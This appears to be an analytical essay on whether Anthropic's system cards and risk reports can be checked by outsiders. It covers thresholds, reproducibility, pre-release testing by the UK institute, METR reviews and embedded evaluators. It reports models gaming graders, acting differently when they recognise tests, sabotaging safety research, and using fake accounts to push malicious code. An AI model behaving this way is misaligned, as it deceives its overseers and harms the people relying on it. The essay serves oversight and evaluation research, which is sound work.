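Like the AI Transparency Atlas, STREAM measures reporting, not the quality of the tests. It also leaves out human uplift trials and red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. This omission matters more for Anthropic than for Google DeepMind because, by Ho and Berg's narrow definition, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

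### Did later cards fix these faults?

Anthropic has fixed the vague cyber reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major system cards at length, goes through pages of cyber scores in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). For instance, the model had at least partial success 98.4% of the time on a test of attacking the Firefox browser.

The conclusion drawn from those scores is still open to dispute. Anthropic described the model as "getting close to" its second cyber tier, which requires fully autonomous operations and new offensive techniques, but said it had "yet to see" such techniques. Mowshowitz flatly disbelieved this and thought the model had probably already reached that tier. The disagreement mattered less in practice because Anthropic applied safeguards suited to the higher tier anyway.

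Readers could also overestimate how much a model adds if the reported results omit comparisons or error rates. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, complained that Anthropic's security claims for Mythos Preview lacked both a comparison to existing automated tools and false-positive rates, according to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*.

Anthropic now explains its reasoning about biological weapons better but still doesn't state what would change its mind. Its recent cards use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

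Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, after teams had spent up to 16 hours on research exercises with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

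Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Stein-Perlman and the STREAM researchers had asked the same question more than a year earlier. The teams also reported significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so users with a better setup might get more out of it.

Part of the difficulty is that the tests are now too easy to measure the limits of the models' abilities. Mowshowitz argued in his 5.1 review that the evaluations for CB-2 and for automated AI research had shifted from formal tests to "vibe checks", as models kept reaching the top of the scale. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting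 several weeks, but it also had to rely on other evidence, including trends and information from Anthropic.

The thresholds have also changed. Under the old wording, a CB-2 model was one that could help attackers obtain and use such weapons. The Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 uses the newer, more demanding wording about replacing scarce experts, which Anthropic presented as a clarification. A model that falls short of the new standard might still meet the old one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses danger across several models, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

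In June 2026, Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic was setting its thresholds too high. He thought Mythos 5 had probably crossed "the real CB-2", meaning the danger that motivates the policy. Access to the model helped participants more than specialist knowledge did, and the top two teams in one exercise were generalists. He thought Anthropic's safeguards were good, but called the approach "mitigation by vibes". His main objection was that it works only for a company with good judgement, including under commercial pressure, and he doubted that most other developers would behave as well. A stated threshold is useful because it limits what a company can later persuade itself is acceptable.

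### The dispute over AI research

The sharpest disagreement about the 5.2 card is over Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz thought this was wrong and accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

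METR (2026) also evaluated Mythos 5.2 itself and thought the model probably could not *fully* automate AI research, though it was uncertain. This supports Anthropic less than it may seem to, because a model could double the pace of research while people still did the parts it was bad at. METR also wrote those observations in September, before it finished the acceleration estimate, and it refers readers to the later work for the broader picture.

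In his 5.1 review, Mowshowitz explained that Anthropic's threshold, a "2x multiplier", requires far more than letting each person get twice as much done. If METR's 1.9 measures the same thing, the model is just short of the threshold, and the gap is well within the margin of error. If it measures something less demanding, Anthropic's decision is easier to defend, but the company needs to explain the difference between the two measures.

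Readers have had trouble checking this judgement before. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most direct evidence concerned a past research advance, but this was also the evidence the company was "least able to substantiate publicly" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos #3*).

### Conclusions about alignment

The 2025 critics focused mostly on models' capabilities. Recent cards also include claims about models' tendencies, which are harder to support with a score. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A published critique of that card praised its honesty but said the methods did not justify such a confident rating.

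One concern was that monitors can miss things if they only read the model's written reasoning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs of exploiting a grader in about 0.5% of episodes, and of being aware of one in about 5%. The 0.5% includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless, so it doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. But it suggests that a low rate in the written reasoning is weak evidence of a low rate overall, and Anthropic acknowledged that reading the reasoning may not be enough.

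The critique also objected to Anthropic's use of a closely related model as a judge. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training records and scored how well the successor followed Claude's constitution. A version of Opus 4.7 was also one of two investigators in roughly 2,600 automated audit sessions. Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.7 gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, but that check can't detect a blind spot that both models share.

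The most serious problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, the model became moderately more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse. The cause of this change is uncertain, because suppressing one meaningless pattern reduced the model's talk of being tested about as much as suppressing those representations did. Either way, it is hard to know how well good behaviour in the tests predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

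The possibility that models recognise tests has become a more pressing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The paper concludes that developers should rely less on pre-release testing and more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

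For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure that counts only transcripts where awareness of the test seems to have shaped something the model did. The figure was 43%, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with tracking this but objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know how much to discount the alignment results.

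*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

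This work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next-best model, about 30%. If Fable 5.2 was recognising many of those tests without any hint, it would cheat more often in real work than the 10% rate suggests.

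## Can outsiders check what the cards say?

Outsiders can check a system card in three ways. They can rerun a published test to see whether they get the same score, test the model before its release, or examine the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the card's conclusions. Rerunning a test requires only access to the released model. Testing before release requires an invitation from the developer, and examining the evidence usually requires confidential documents as well.

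### Repeating the published results

In 2026, Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer through its public API, the service developers use to build on the model.

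Simula's team, led by Michael Riegler, studied the documents and did not evaluate the models. Its finding is therefore evidence that readers have to trust Anthropic about the scores, not evidence that the scores are wrong. The team found similar practices across the industry.

Anthropic's safeguards also make outside testing harder. When they flag a request sent to Fable 5 through the API, the model refuses to answer. A tester can count the refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a choice between trying to measure Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. At that rate, counting refusals as failures could lower the result by up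 to about eight points on a test scored by the share of tasks solved. Independent benchmarkers could not run Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

In June 2026, outsiders temporarily lost access to Fable 5 too. The US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both down for every user to comply.

Simula credited Anthropic with telling readers more than OpenAI and Google did about how its models compare with competitors, and about contamination, which happens when a developer accidentally trains a model on test material. But Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Those details matter because rerunning a test does not expose contamination. A model that has seen the answers will score as well for an outsider as it did for Anthropic. Outsiders can write new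 questions and check whether the score drops, but only Anthropic can search the training data.

The team also objected to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. This was probably Anthropic's original restriction on using the model to develop other frontier language models, which the company changed two days after launch. When a safeguard is hidden, a tester who fails to repeat a result will find it very hard to tell whether the low score came from the model, the test setup or the safeguard.

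Simula's harshest criticism was that Anthropic gave Mythos 5's safety problems little prominence in the card, beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic did report there that the UK AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older Claude models to compromise safety research tasks, working against attempts to study its own behaviour. It also reported that the model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the text a model reads. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

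The criticism seems fair about safety research. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and nobody who stopped reading there would expect a sevenfold increase. (The ratio doesn't show how common the behaviour was, since seven times a tiny rate is still small.)

The criticism is weaker on self-harm. In the card's own summary, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said changes to claude.ai's system prompt had largely fixed them. But businesses that use the model through the API don't automatically get that prompt, so the fix may not protect their users.

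### Testing before release

An outside tester found the sevenfold increase, and Anthropic published it in the system card. How much an outside tester can find depends on the access it gets.

In June 2024, Stein-Perlman complained that the UK institute seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access" to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He inferred this partly because Anthropic hadn't mentioned deeper access, and he expected it to do so if it had given any. Anthropic had also described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Testers without such techniques may find a model harmless only because it refuses to answer, while users have much more time to get past refusals and can try tricks that people discover later. Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Stein-Perlman still thought shallow testing was better than none.

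The institute later got much deeper access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and its normal safeguards off, and that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested.

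In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the Mythos 5.1 card, it attributed this to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

On September 9, Ruberry (2026) reported for Semafor in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its next model to the institute. The model was Mythos 5.1, released to approved partners on September 1. Anthropic's refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cited a *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations did get access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

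*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that there was a second case by September 25. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had checked them. That request probably explains the second case. It is less clear whether it explains Mythos 5.1, which may have launched before the request. Anthropic also had the option of delaying a release until both governments had finished.

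American testing can only partly replace British testing if the public learns less from it. Ruberry noted growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's AI security framework.

The British government announced on October 12 that the institute would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But he would not promise that the arrangement would last, because Britain relies on "someone else's technology" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). It is unconfirmed whether the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before the model was released four weeks later.

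OpenAI also has a good record here, and the AI Safety Index listed more outside testers for GPT-5.5 than for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has also let METR look beyond test scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning before release. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. METR (2025) carried out another evaluation and risk assessment before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

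### Auditing Anthropic's reasoning

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Opus 4.7 has only one listed tester, which fits the complaint about footprint. The 2026 reviewers made the complaint about audits against almost every company. That complaint also needs some qualification, because METR has been reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk since October 2025, though its reviews cover Anthropic's risk reports and not its system cards.

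A system card covers the model or models in one release, while a risk report covers Anthropic's models as a group at a given date, including ones that the public cannot use. In the August 2026 report, which covered the period up to July 15, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. Such a model would normally have no system card.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotaging their assigned work in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR asked for additional confidential evidence to follow up on particular arguments. METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that the process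 would not be robust against a developer trying to game it.

Anthropic sometimes revises a report while METR is reviewing it. METR (2026) reviewed both the February 11 and March 3 versions of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, published both reviews, and recommended the earlier review to readers. Publishing both is good practice because reviewing only the corrected version would hide any problems that Anthropic had just fixed. In its review of the March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

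In May, METR (2026) did the same with the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published one review of the original text and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and again recommended the first review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the same section of the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with Anthropic about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. This disagreement is important because an early-warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model reaches it, ideally while the risk is still low. Anthropic could therefore have been right about the risk in July but too slow to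 recognise that its models had reached the threshold.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also opened themselves to METR's scrutiny, joining Anthropic in an early 2026 pilot exercise on whether AI agents working inside the companies might escape their control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise. Anthropic is more unusual in having its published arguments repeatedly reviewed by METR.

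### What the August report disclosed

When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced classifiers, separate programs that block attempts to get help with biological weapons. The August report also revealed that these classifiers did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026, a gap that outside testing of the model could hardly have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage led with the higher misalignment rating.

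Anthropic had missed the gap in its earlier documents, even though these classifiers were among the protections it relied on when it released Opus 4. An ordinary customer trying to break the safeguards would have found the classifiers working and had no reason to suspect that they were off elsewhere. The disclosure shows that a system card can describe a safeguard accurately for customers while the company fails to apply it to everyone using the model. There is no evidence in the disclosure that any contractor tried to build a weapon.

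An earlier hint of such problems came in April 2026, when Anthropic admitted in its risk document for Mythos Preview to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called the August edition a moderately positive update because Anthropic had volunteered a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. He expected a company like Anthropic to make mistakes at least this bad, but not to tell the public about all of them. His verdict assumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst, which ordinary readers cannot check.

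### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to address that problem by having every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow development and compared it to having supervisors work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to doing it regardless of what others did.

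Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Its examples were information about computing power and training, which are among the subjects on which Stanford's transparency index found AI companies most secretive. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators see the confidential evidence and the public gets their conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

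Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix's *Anthropic Opens Employee-Like Access to an Outside AI Oversight Body* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had praised Amodei's proposal, but by October 19 OpenAI had not announced a similar plan.

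A month before METR's team moved in, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objected that METR has too few people for the job, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

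The objection about authority is the strongest. A banking supervisor has legal powers, while METR is a guest. The ties are a real concern too, but METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public, most recently over the early-warning threshold. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a different point, that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. (Her own organisation is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

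METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

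That is a plausible reason, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about what it meant. Another expert might have weighed it differently and reached an estimate quite different from METR's 1.9, but nobody can make that assessment without access to the evidence.
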